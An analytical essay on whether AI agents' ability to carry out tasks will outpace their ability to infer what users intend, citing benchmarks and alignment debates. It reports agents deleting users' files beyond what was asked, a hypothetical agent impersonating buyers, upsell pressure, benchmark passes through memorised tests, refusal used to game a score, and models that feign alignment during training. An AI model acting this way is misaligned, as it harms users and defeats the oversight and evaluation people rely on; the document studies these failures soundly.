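# Will AI capability outpace intent inference? The evidence and how to test the claim

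## Carrying out a task and knowing which task is meant

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a command line, that it uses step by step to finish a job for a person. People seldom describe the job completely, so a useful agent must be able both to work out which task the person has in mind and to carry it out. Most tests of AI models measure only how well they carry out tasks.

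An agent can understand what a person wants and still botch the work. In early 2026, Nick Davidov, a San Francisco investor, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, Davidov agreed, and a folder with 15 years of family photos disappeared. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run a delete command on what the agent took for a separate, empty folder. If that account is right, the agent never concluded that Davidov wanted the photos deleted.

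TechRadar reported a starker case in *'I broke something'*. A developer told a coding agent to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test environment contained 614 folders that were pointers to the live files, and the agent's clean-up followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 of those files. Since the developer had already said to leave the originals alone, explaining the aim further would have changed nothing, which suggests the problem was in the execution.

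An assistant can execute every command successfully and satisfy the literal wording of a request, yet still produce the wrong result. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example: the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The example comes from the October 2025 version; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a later revision in August 2026.

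Milder versions are easy to overlook because nothing breaks. In Anthropic's demonstration *Organize files across your desktop*, the user asks Cowork to sort scattered files by their contents. The agent puts more than 180 items into five folders, for screenshots, photos, videos, documents and projects, and removes a few empty files and folders. Anthropic lists a preferred folder structure and rules for what to keep, archive or delete as optional context, but the user gave neither, so the agent chose for itself. Someone who looks for files by client or date would have to ask for the whole job again. In its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic warned of "some chance that Claude might misinterpret your instructions" and advised users to give very clear guidance about destructive actions.

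These cases show that a model can succeed at one of the two abilities and fail at the other. **Capability**, also called execution, is how well a model carries out a fully stated task. **Intent inference** is working out what a person wants from an incomplete request. A mistake is a failure of intent inference if a complete statement of the task would have prevented it, and a failure of capability otherwise.

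That question does not settle every case, because a model may know what a person means and still not act on it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants quick coding hints and help with emails, mentions that money is tight, and wonders about a paid plan. An assistant that pushes the upgrade anyway may have understood the user correctly. An assistant may also understand a request and refuse it, often properly, as when a library assistant declines to print a whole copyrighted book. Willingness to do what a person means is separate from both capability and intent inference. The *Model Spec* blurs this distinction a little, since its category of "misaligned goals" covers misalignment, misunderstanding and deception by a third party, for instance through instructions hidden in a website. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the category reasonable but suggests splitting it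 by why the model is trying to do the wrong thing. The split matters a good deal for a forecast, because neither better inference nor a more detailed request will fix a model that pursues some other aim.

### Interpretation and elicitation

Intent inference has two parts. One is **interpretation**, which means correctly inferring the person's aim from the evidence already available: the wording, the earlier conversation, the files, and general knowledge of what people tend to want. Someone who pastes only an error message into a chat probably wants an explanation, while someone who pastes code with failing tests probably wants a fix. OpenAI's guidance for such cases is to assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid asking trivial questions.

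Interpreting a request well also means recognizing its limits. A user who describes a quarrel with a colleague presumably wants it to end, but hasn't asked the assistant to write to the colleague, and OpenAI's text forbids the assistant from doing so on its own.

Current models can do a lot from a short request. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. The model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games, and Mollick thought it understood at once what he wanted. This is impressive, but it is weak evidence about intent inference because many different games would have pleased him. Interpretation gets hard when a request is short and the person would accept only a few of the possible results.

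Sometimes an assistant doesn't have enough evidence to infer what the user wants. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a shopping test in which a simulated customer wants a particular toy excavator for children of three and over, but opens by saying "I need something to keep him busy". Even a very capable assistant could not infer the excavator from that sentence. It needs **elicitation**, which means getting the missing evidence, mainly by noticing a gap and asking a useful question before acting.

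Noticing that a request is incomplete and asking for the missing details are different skills, and *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for grading what agents can do, places them on separate levels. At the lower level, an agent recognises that "book a flight" lacks information it needs. At the higher level, it talks with the user until it knows the route, time, airline and ticket class. An agent could easily reach the lower level and still ask about a less important detail, such as the seat.

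Asking about everything is no solution either. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list what a question costs when an agent is partway through a long job: it interrupts the person, it holds up the work until the answer comes, and too many questions wear away the person's trust. Their ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information exceeds these costs. In the simplest case, where an answer would settle the matter completely, let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

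*p* × *L* > *c*.

An agent that is 95% sure an old folder is rubbish should still ask before permanently erasing it, because *L* may be enormous. The agent can also make *L* smaller by moving doubtful files to an archive. A wrong guess then takes the user a minute to fix, and far fewer questions are worth asking. OpenAI describes a user who wants to clear newsletters and old promotions from an inbox. The recommended reply offers to show the list before unsubscribing from anything, and to archive the promotions, which the user had said to delete.

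### What a request can leave out

An underspecified request omits or leaves ambiguous some information the agent needs in order to do what the person wants. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts this missing information into three kinds, which fit the folder request well.

| Kind of gap | What the request leaves open | In "clean up this folder" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The final result, and what counts as finished | Should the agent sort the files, or thin them out? |
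| Context | The files, people, sources and tools involved | Two subfolders are called "Reports": which one is current? |
| Constraint | What the agent may do, and what it must leave alone | May it delete anything at all? |

A request's goal, context or constraints can each be ambiguous or missing. In one of the paper's tasks, the complete request tells the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal tells it to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal only names the file. The example for context is a sales report task with the instruction about which source is authoritative removed. The example for constraints is a scheduling task in which the agent must find three meeting slots and draft an invitation, with a ban on opening protected profiles and credentials either made vague or deleted.

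Constraint gaps need to be measured differently from the others, because an agent that has not heard about a constraint can finish the job without difficulty. An agent with no goal, by contrast, has nothing to aim at, and one that cannot tell which data to use may end up searching for it. Huang and colleagues therefore score completion and compliance separately, and count a run as a success only if the agent finished the work and respected the restrictions.

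A missing constraint is a fair test of intent inference only if the agent could have known about it. Pu and colleagues discard some of their altered tasks for this reason. If they cut "find me all users between the age of 18-34" down to "find me all users", the result is a complete request for something else, and nobody could tell that an age range had been removed. The scheduling task is close to this case. With the ban deleted, the request even encourages the agent to use any validation material that looks useful, but the scoring still applies the ban. A careful assistant might hesitate to open a file full of credentials, but only on general principles, since nothing in the request would prompt it to.

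Studies also use different labels. Pu and colleagues use four kinds, and they separate "input" (which dataset or database) from context. They treat whether "top customers" means the largest by revenue or by number of orders as a constraint, though under the definitions in the table it looks more like part of the goal. They use "underspecification" only for missing information and treat ambiguity separately. Two papers that report on constraint gaps may therefore be describing different things.

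### How researchers test models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that different models face the same test. Most benchmarks state each task in full. Dai and colleagues explain that anyone measuring how well a model writes code has to specify the problem and the tests exactly, because otherwise a low score could mean either that the model codes badly or only that it misread the request. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a benchmark also needs outcomes that a machine can mark right or wrong, which favours clear-cut tasks over messier real work.

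Benchmarks of professional work often spell out the task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark in which every assignment comes with a detailed brief. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* observed that on GDPval, OpenAI's test built from tasks in 44 occupations, models seemed to do best when the brief, data and requirements were all provided, and less well in occupations that involve working out what a client wants but hasn't said. A high score on such a test measures capability but gives almost no information about intent inference, because the people who wrote the task had already worked out what was wanted.

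Researchers can measure intent inference by taking tasks that models already complete, removing some of the information, and running the models again. A model's full-information score is its success rate on the original tasks, and its withheld-information score is its success rate on the reduced tasks. The intent gap is the first score minus the second. A model that completed 80% of the original tasks and 50% of the reduced ones would have an intent gap of 30 percentage points.

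Testing elicitation requires someone to answer the agent's questions, and hiring people for thousands of runs is expensive. Researchers mostly use a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user and is given the true task. Pu and colleagues' simulator answers questions about the information they removed and, for anything else, tells the agent to use its best judgement. Dai and colleagues' simulator starts out vague and becomes more definite as the conversation goes on. After every turn, they also ask the assistant, in a separate conversation, to rank 15 candidate tasks by how likely each is to be the one the user wants. Some of the models also attach a confidence score to each candidate. This measures the model's estimate of the user's intent separately from its actions. A model that spreads its confidence over many candidates but starts work anyway has detected the ambiguity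 without acting on it.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and runs its actions. Harnesses can differ in how much of the available evidence they show the model and in how easy they make it to stop and ask. Because a test of a model is nearly always a test of its harness too, Huang and colleagues ran each of their five models in each of four harnesses.

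In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades each attempt, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. What the model learns depends on what the grade rewards. Dai and colleagues, for example, trained a small model with a reward that rises as the model ranks the intended task higher and falls a little with every turn of conversation, so a question increases the reward only if it improves the ranking enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra turn.

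### The question for a forecaster

At the end of 2026, AI models are very good at carrying out tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A shortfall like this could come from failing to carry out the task or from misunderstanding which task was meant, and a forecaster would expect different things to fix each problem. The question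 to forecast is whether AI models will get better at working out what people want as fast as they get better at doing it.

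## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

The prediction that capability will outpace intent inference can mean any of three things. The level claim is that models are worse at working out what people want than at carrying out a stated task. The trend claim is that they are improving more slowly at the first than at the second. The constraint claim is that intent inference is, or will become, the binding constraint, meaning that improving it would raise overall success more than improving any other factor. People often give evidence for one of these claims and conclude another.

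Suppose an agent succeeds at an incomplete request only if it works out the intent and then carries out the task. Suppose also that the two steps are independent. Exactly one claim is true in each of these invented cases.

| The only true claim | Capability, last year and now | Intent inference, last year and now | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 68%, 70% | 20%, 40% | One request in ten is incomplete; one attempt |
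| Trend | 60%, 75% | 94%, 95% | Every request is incomplete; one attempt |
| Constraint | 68%, 70% | 75%, 85% | Every request is incomplete; three attempts, and the agent can tell when one has failed |

In the level case, the model infers the wrong intent from most incomplete requests, but few of the requests it receives are incomplete. Perfect intent inference would therefore raise overall success only from about 66% to 70%, while perfect execution would raise it to 94%. In the trend case, the model rarely infers the wrong intent, so better inference would help little, and its failures come mainly from execution.

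The constraint case depends on retries. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time will succeed at least once in three tries about 97% of the time. Retrying doesn't correct a misread request, because the agent checks its work against the wrong aim. Intent inference therefore limits this agent even though its score for intent inference is higher than its score for capability and rising faster. Coding agents, which run tests and try again, may be in roughly this position.

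### What researchers have claimed

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) state the constraint claim bluntly in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which describes a test built at the data company Scale AI. They write that "judgment, not raw capability, is the binding constraint". By judgment they mean knowing when to carry on alone and when to ask for help, which is part of elicitation. The models they tested did well when given full information and badly when they had to ask for it.

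The result depends heavily on which tasks Trinh and colleagues kept. They kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model came close to 90% when given every missing detail. Because models turned out to ask badly, this selection guarantees that asking limits their scores more than execution does. The result doesn't show how common such tasks are in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues also rejected any missing detail that an agent could guess or find by searching, so a model gets no credit for interpreting vague requests well.

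Dai and colleagues conclude that working out the user's task "is becoming a primary bottleneck". "Becoming" implies a change over time, but they compared 14 models in a single round of tests, so their evidence shows the current level of performance rather than a trend. With the vaguest users, the models picked the intended task from 15 candidates 22% to 32% of the time on average, depending on the domain. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

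The models averaged 22% on the shopping tasks, while the same models scored between 81% and 88% on a test of shopping capability. This gap supports the level claim less strongly than it seems to, because the two figures come from different tests and the 22% would presumably be higher if the 14 wrong products were less like the right one. It is fairer to compare scores on the same tasks with full information and with information withheld. The argument for "becoming" is that identifying the right task matters more as models learn to do more tasks. This is plausible, and it could be true even if intent inference were improving quickly.

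In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they think there is "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. But they are writing about how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, and a task can be open-ended without being unclear. A research brief may spell out everything its author wants and still be hard to carry out. Conversely, "Book a flight" is an incomplete request, but a program could easily check the ticket against the traveller's actual wishes. Kapoor and colleagues also mention early results in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by frontier agents. Those results show poor performance at one date, and a second measurement would be needed to show that the gap is growing.

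Barath Raghavan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier make the level claim in absolute terms. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (September 2026), they wrote of AI that grasping the unstated context of a request "is not yet among its skills". Taken literally, this is too strong, because models act sensibly on many short requests, and a forecaster would want to know how often they fail. In July, Schneier and Raghavan had predicted in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that agents would get better at avoiding such mistakes, just as they have become better at resisting prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads). That prediction is compatible with both the trend claim and its opposite, because intent inference can improve and still do so more slowly than capability.

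### The Genie coefficient

To track this progress, Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, propose measuring the gap between what a user asked an agent to do and what the agent did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of economic inequality. It covers two kinds of misbehaviour. A "Dionysus" genie takes the request literally and delivers the wrong thing, such as changing the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. A "golem" genie delivers the right thing but does damage on the way, such as getting a concert ticket by posing as millions of buyers in the online queue. The measure excludes plain errors, such as fetching the second quarter's figures when the user wanted the third's, and cases where an outsider tricks the agent.

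Researchers would run the agent in a sealed copy of a real system and give it real tools that it could misuse. They would plant a tempting misreading or shortcut in each task, and some tasks would have no honest solution. They could also give the same request in several contexts that call for different actions. Human judges would then decide whether the agent acted on the request as a reasonable person would have understood it.

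Schneier and Raghavan want the score to describe the model and its harness together, so they would run each model in several harnesses that give it different amounts of freedom. They would weight each failure by the harm it would cause and score an agent on its worst behaviour. They also warn against measuring genie behaviour on its own, because an agent could get a perfect score by refusing, stalling or asking endless questions.

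So far this is a design, without a formula or results, and it is better suited to measuring risk than to testing any of the three claims. An agent that breaks into an airline's database may know that the user would object, in which case the problem is its willingness to comply, not its intent inference. Because failures are weighted by harm, an agent with a new power, such as access to a bank account, could score worse than its predecessor even if it understands people better. Scoring the worst behaviour also makes the result depend on the number of runs. An agent that goes wrong in 2% of runs has about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50. To forecast intent inference, it would be better to report how often Dionysus failures alone happen, without weighting them.

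The essay also claims that no major benchmark measures whether AI does what people mean. In *The Genie Problem* (EHO Musings, 2026), a newsletter writer who builds websites with AI agents replies that people have discussed intent and tried to measure it since ChatGPT appeared. The writer is right that such attempts predate the essay. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposed a way to test whether a model responds to a user's underlying aim or to superficial differences in wording, and found that larger models generally did better, though not always. Trinh and colleagues published their benchmark three months before the essay.

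The newsletter proposes watching what an agent does when its next step would exceed the authority the user has granted, such as whether it asks for approval before using a password it finds stored in plain text. Researchers can find such steps in an agent's logs, which makes them easier to count than misreadings of intent. But the count would miss harmless misunderstandings, such as files sorted into unhelpful folders. The writer also concedes that the hard part is telling trivial decisions from those that need approval, which again depends on what the user would want.

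### Choosing a scale

Suppose a model's capability rises from 80% to 90% while its intent inference rises from 30% to 45%. Which improved faster depends on the scale. Intent inference gained more in percentage points, 15 against 10. But capability gained more in log-odds, which are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a success rate *p*. It rose by 0.81, from 1.39 to 2.20, while intent inference rose by 0.65, from −0.85 to −0.20.

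| Scale | Capability | Intent inference | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | up 10 | up 15 | Intent inference |
| Error rate | down by half (20% to 10%) | down by about a fifth (70% to 55%) | Capability |
| Log-odds | up 0.81 | up 0.65 | Capability |

Percentage points are the right measure for someone counting useful results. A company deciding whether to use the model would care that it now understands 150 more out of 1,000 incomplete requests than before. The error rate is the right measure when failures are the main concern. If an employee has to find and repair every failure, halving the error rate halves the repairs, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

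Log-odds are better for comparing progress from different starting points and for projecting it forward. Another gain of 10 points would take capability to 100% and leave no room for more, whereas constant gains in log-odds never reach 100%. If both abilities keep gaining log-odds at the same rate as before for three more periods, capability will reach about 99% and intent inference about 85%. The gap will have shrunk from 45 points to 14, even though capability gained more log-odds in every period. Two forecasters who agree on every number could therefore disagree about whether capability had outpaced intent inference, if one looks at the gap in points and the other at gains in log-odds.

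Log-odds can mislead because they magnify small differences near 0% and 100%. On a test with 100 tasks, going from 98 successes to 99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, so one more success counts for more than the whole rise from 30% to 45%. Faulty tasks are also a problem, because if a tenth of the tasks are impossible, a flawless model will stop at 90% and seem to have stalled.

### Choosing a measure of capability

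Much of the evidence for fast-rising capability comes from coding benchmarks, whose builders have tried hard to remove ambiguity. The original SWE-bench gave an agent a problem report from an open-source project and graded its fix with tests the agent could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Each task had three reviewers, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI released a set of 500 that had passed. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one, though the new set also had a larger share of easy tasks.

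Many of the faults were real. In one task, the bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required a warning in exact words that the project's maintainers had agreed on elsewhere, so nobody could have inferred them from the report. But OpenAI itself considered the filter probably overzealous, and one this strict is also likely to discard ordinarily vague tasks, where a good colleague would make a sensible guess or ask. A rising score on the remaining tasks may therefore be no evidence of improvement on ambiguous work.

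Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, filled the gaps instead. For each task, people wrote a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests expected. Deng and colleagues say they are testing whether models can implement a solution, not whether they can resolve ambiguity. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The tests accept only a narrow range of solutions, and a model without the extra details may write a good one that fails, so the drop can't simply be read as an intent gap.

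Some ambiguity survived the screening and distorted later scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from the screened set that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, and 18.8% had tests for features that the description never mentioned. Newer models could pass some of these because they had seen the material in training. On one task, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't state. The model had recalled it from the software's release notes. Someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken this recall for excellent intent inference.

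OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it has since withdrawn that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce, and some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. In a separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong contributor judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable and likened them to a test of mind-reading. If the 30% estimate is right, a model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, so the best models must be passing some of those tasks through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

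A forecaster can avoid much of this by discarding any task whose complete version has an unfair test, then measuring the intent gap directly. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) offers a starting point. It turns each of 75 fully specified tasks from three coding benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, into a conversation with a user simulator that has the requirements. If an impossible test remains, the model fails both versions of that task, which makes the measured intent gap too small but cannot create one.

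### What a forecast must name

Here is a version of the trend claim that someone could check. Take 1,000 requests that office workers have sent to AI agents, and have each worker write out in full what they wanted. Between December 2026 and December 2027, the best public model's success at working out the intent of the original requests, with the workers as judges, will gain less in log-odds than its success at carrying out the full versions. Any such forecast has to name five things:

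1. The population of tasks, including what share of the requests are incomplete and whether the agent may ask questions. A random sample of real requests and a set that nobody can finish without asking can give opposite answers to the constraint claim.
2. The models, along with their harness, reasoning settings and number of attempts. Dai and colleagues ran their models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and Trinh and colleagues passed a model if any of three attempts succeeded. "The best public model at each date" is a workable choice, but it may mean comparing models from different companies.
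3. The scale, with the starting value of each score. The level claim needs both scores to come from the same tasks.
4. The date, or two dates for the trend claim. Half of the tasks should stay private until the second date, so that no model can have learned them in training.
5. Who judges the intent. Hidden tests are cheap but may enforce something that nobody asked for. The person who made the request knows most about it, but may decide what they wanted only after seeing the result. Outside judges avoid that problem, but they may disagree about what a request implies. Even on the narrower matter of which SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken, OpenAI's engineers counted 249 and its AI-assisted review counted 200.

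## Reasons to expect intent inference to keep up or fall behind

Most of the theory behind this forecast comes from a debate about whether AI alignment will keep up as models become more capable. Alignment means getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions. That requires a system both to know what people want and to be willing to do it, whereas intent inference requires only the knowledge. Some well-known reasons for pessimism about alignment therefore give little reason for pessimism about intent inference.

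### The case for keeping up

The simplest argument that intent inference will keep up is based on how language models are trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next words in an enormous amount of human text. What people write depends on what they want, so predicting it well requires some grasp of what they want. Larger models trained on more text predict it better, so their intent inference should improve along with their other capabilities.

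This works better for interpretation than for elicitation. During this phase of training, the model guesses how a fixed text continues and can't ask the writer anything, so it gets practice at guessing but not at deciding when a guess isn't good enough.

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 already showed part of alignment to be easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had thought. He was addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, a group known for its pessimism about alignment. According to Barnett, MIRI had expected it to be hard to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. Soares had illustrated the problem with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods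 the room. Barnett argued that GPT-4 gives sensible answers about which outcomes are good, and usually does what a user intends rather than what the user literally said.

In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of, and that the hard part was getting human values into its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but was never impossible for lack of good ones. Bensinger added that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences, because training will correct the bad predictions that come from misunderstanding human psychology, while a system with bad goals may predict perfectly well. Barnett had already granted in the post that understanding values and caring about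 them are different. He argued that people can now ask a model for a usable judgement, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie or stay silent.

The two sides disagree less about the future of intent inference than they seem to. What a user means by a request is a fact about the world, so by Bensinger's reasoning a model's beliefs about it should improve along with its other beliefs. Barnett's evidence is limited because it concerns a preference nearly everyone shares, wanting the cauldron filled without a flood, while people differ about how they want their files sorted. One commenter objected that asking GPT-4 what is good is no better than asking whoever answers a random phone number. The commenter was thinking of superintelligence, but the comparison also fits ordinary requests. A sensible stranger would know to avoid the flood but not which of two "Reports" folders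 is current. Another commenter replied that a model built into a system has context the stranger lacks, which is true if the harness gives the model that context.

Beren Millidge offers a more general reason for optimism. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, and that the easier ability should carry over more reliably to new situations. If so, a model's grasp of what people want should extend at least as far as its ability to act. He gives several kinds of evidence:

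- Reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, are often a small component on top of the main model, and developers put little effort into them, yet they work.
- Checking a proof is easier than finding one.
- Young children know what they want long before they can get it.
- A judge who is unsure can simply assume the worst, while someone acting in the world has to handle uncertainty in just the right way to get anywhere.

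Most of this evidence is weaker when whoever judges the result is not the person who wanted it. An assistant has to work out what someone else wants, so it lacks the direct knowledge a child has of its own wants. A proof checker is given the theorem, but a model judging a tidied folder may not know what the owner wanted. An assistant that assumed the worst whenever it was unsure would refuse much of its work. Millidge's argument gives good reason to expect models to recognise a good result once the aim is clear, but weaker reason to expect them to identify an unclear aim.

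Competition should also push developers to fix misreadings, because users prefer models that do what they mean, and developers can see when users rephrase a request, undo a change or leave. But users pay for better execution too, so competition is a reason to expect both abilities to improve, but not to expect them to improve at the same speed. Users' reactions are also an imperfect guide. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives the example of human ratings that reward agreeableness more than sincerity. Similarly, users may rate a model that starts confidently above one that asks a sensible question, at least until they see the result.

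### The case for falling behind

Reinforcement learning is cheapest when a program can grade the attempts, for example by checking a proof or running tests. But a program can only grade against a goal that someone has already stated. If developers train mostly on such tasks, models will get a lot of practice at carrying out clear requests but little at working out what unclear ones mean, and capability will outpace intent inference.

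Developers can get around this, however, by withholding part of a gradable task and letting the model question a user simulator during training, much as Dai and colleagues did. Practice at clear tasks may also help with unclear ones. The Goodfire essay points out that nobody can prove a hard theorem without being fairly good at thinking in general, and some of that general ability should help in interpreting a request. So this argument is a reason to expect a widening gap only while developers neglect unclear tasks and practice at clear ones does little to improve performance on them.

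The best-known argument that intent inference will fall behind comes from Soares, whose 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem* argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. His first premise is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, so skills learned in one place work in many others. His second premise is that nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. He concludes that when a system's abilities leap ahead, its good behaviour will fail to follow. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and, in doing so, gave them a taste for food and sex. Once people were clever enough to understand evolution, they kept those tastes and invented condoms, which let them have sex without leaving descendants.

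Millidge wrote his essay against this view. In the discussion of Barnett's post, a commenter raised a different objection, that developers decide what training penalises and so can penalise a wrong preference as heavily as a false belief. The reply was that a system with an unrelated goal might behave well in training only because it had worked out that its programmers wanted it to.

Forecasting intent inference doesn't require settling this dispute, because Soares is writing about what a system pursues, not what it knows. He expects models to keep improving on tests of moral judgement before the leap, and says in advance that he would not count this against his view. Presumably he would treat better scores on intent inference the same way. His argument would then fit any result on such tests between now and the end of 2027, so it shouldn't change a forecast of those results in either direction.

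The Goodfire essay supports Soares's view but adds a mechanism that does apply here. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2. Sooner or later, code that relies on the answer will fail, and a capable model will trace the fault and correct it. But if a model has learned to make people psychologically dependent on it, no such failure occurs to prompt a correction.

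Misread requests fall in between. The user's aim is a fact, so a wrong guess about it is an error like the one about logarithms. But usually only the user can reveal the error, and the user may not notice it or may quietly fix it. If mistakes of intent, unlike mistakes of execution, show up only when someone complains, models will correct them more slowly. This is probably the best reason to expect intent inference to lag.

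The essay also observes that sloppy training can still improve capability. A developer who meant to train a model on weather data but accidentally loaded Spanish Wikipedia would still get a more knowledgeable model. But a user simulator with unrealistic wishes would teach a model to expect wishes that real users don't have. The best reply is that popular assistants have so many users that even if only a small share complain explicitly, their complaints provide a lot of evidence, provided developers collect it and train on it.

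Bensinger's older point is that a system can know what someone means without acting on it. In an essay that Barnett quotes, he described a superintelligence that comes to understand human values fully but still pursues the flawed goal its programmers first wrote down. A milder version could affect ordinary tests if a model realises that a user wants a thorough clean-up but does a quick one because the wording allows it. A complete statement of the task would have ruled out the quick clean-up, so the failure would widen the intent gap even though the model inferred the intent correctly. The best reply is that today's assistants usually do act on what they understand. One commenter in the same discussion suggested that for GPT-4, predicting what people want and fulfilling it are basically the same thing. Researchers can test this by asking a separate question about the user's aim, as Dai and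 colleagues did.

The last argument is that intent inference can fall behind because people ask more of it. As models become more reliable, people give them larger jobs and are unlikely to spell out every decision. Suppose a request leaves *k* decisions open and the model guesses each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. With five open decisions and 95% accuracy on each, that is about 77%. If accuracy improves to 98% but people move on to jobs with twenty open decisions, it falls to about 67%, so a larger share of jobs contain a misunderstanding even though the model has become better at inferring intent.

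Larger jobs demand more of execution as well as of intent inference. Many wrong guesses about intent do little harm or are easy to reverse, and a long job may turn up clues about what the user wants. Still, this argument explains how one forecaster could correctly report steady progress on a fixed test while another correctly reports that users are no happier. It supports the constraint claim but has no bearing on the trend claim as long as the tasks stay the same.

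### When the evidence runs out

More capability can improve a model's guesses about intent only up to a limit set by the available evidence. The highest possible success rate is the probability of the most likely reading given all that evidence. Suppose a request has three possible readings, and nothing in the files, the conversation or general knowledge favours any of them. Any model's guess will be right one time in three. If an old email makes one reading 80% likely, the limit is 80%, and a more capable model might do better than a less capable one by finding the email.

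The agent can raise its success rate by asking the user which of the three readings they meant, and a clear answer takes the rate to 100%. A less informative question, such as "Did you mean the first one?", doesn't help as much. It identifies the right reading a third of the time and otherwise leaves two to guess between, so the agent is right two times in three overall.

This limit can widen the intent gap even when a model interprets requests as well as possible. Suppose a test doesn't let the model ask questions, and the evidence settles 60% of the requests but leaves three equally likely readings of each of the others. A perfect interpreter would identify the right task about 73% of the time. If it completes 70% of the tasks it correctly identifies, its full-information score is 70%, its withheld-information score is about 51%, and its intent gap is 19 points. If its execution then becomes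 perfect, the scores rise to 100% and 73%, and the gap widens to 27 points. Before a forecaster attributes a widening gap or a plateau to a failure of the models, it helps to estimate how many of the requests were too ambiguous for anyone to interpret reliably.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Watching a user for longer is not enough for an agent to work out what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that even an agent that observed everything its user did would need to start with assumptions about how the user makes mistakes.

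In their model, a person has a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The person also has a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and accounts for all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer *R* from it.

Suppose a woman always archives newsletters without reading them. Here are three explanations:

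1. She wants them archived unread, and she does what she wants.
2. She has no preference, and archives them out of habit.
3. She wants to read them, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

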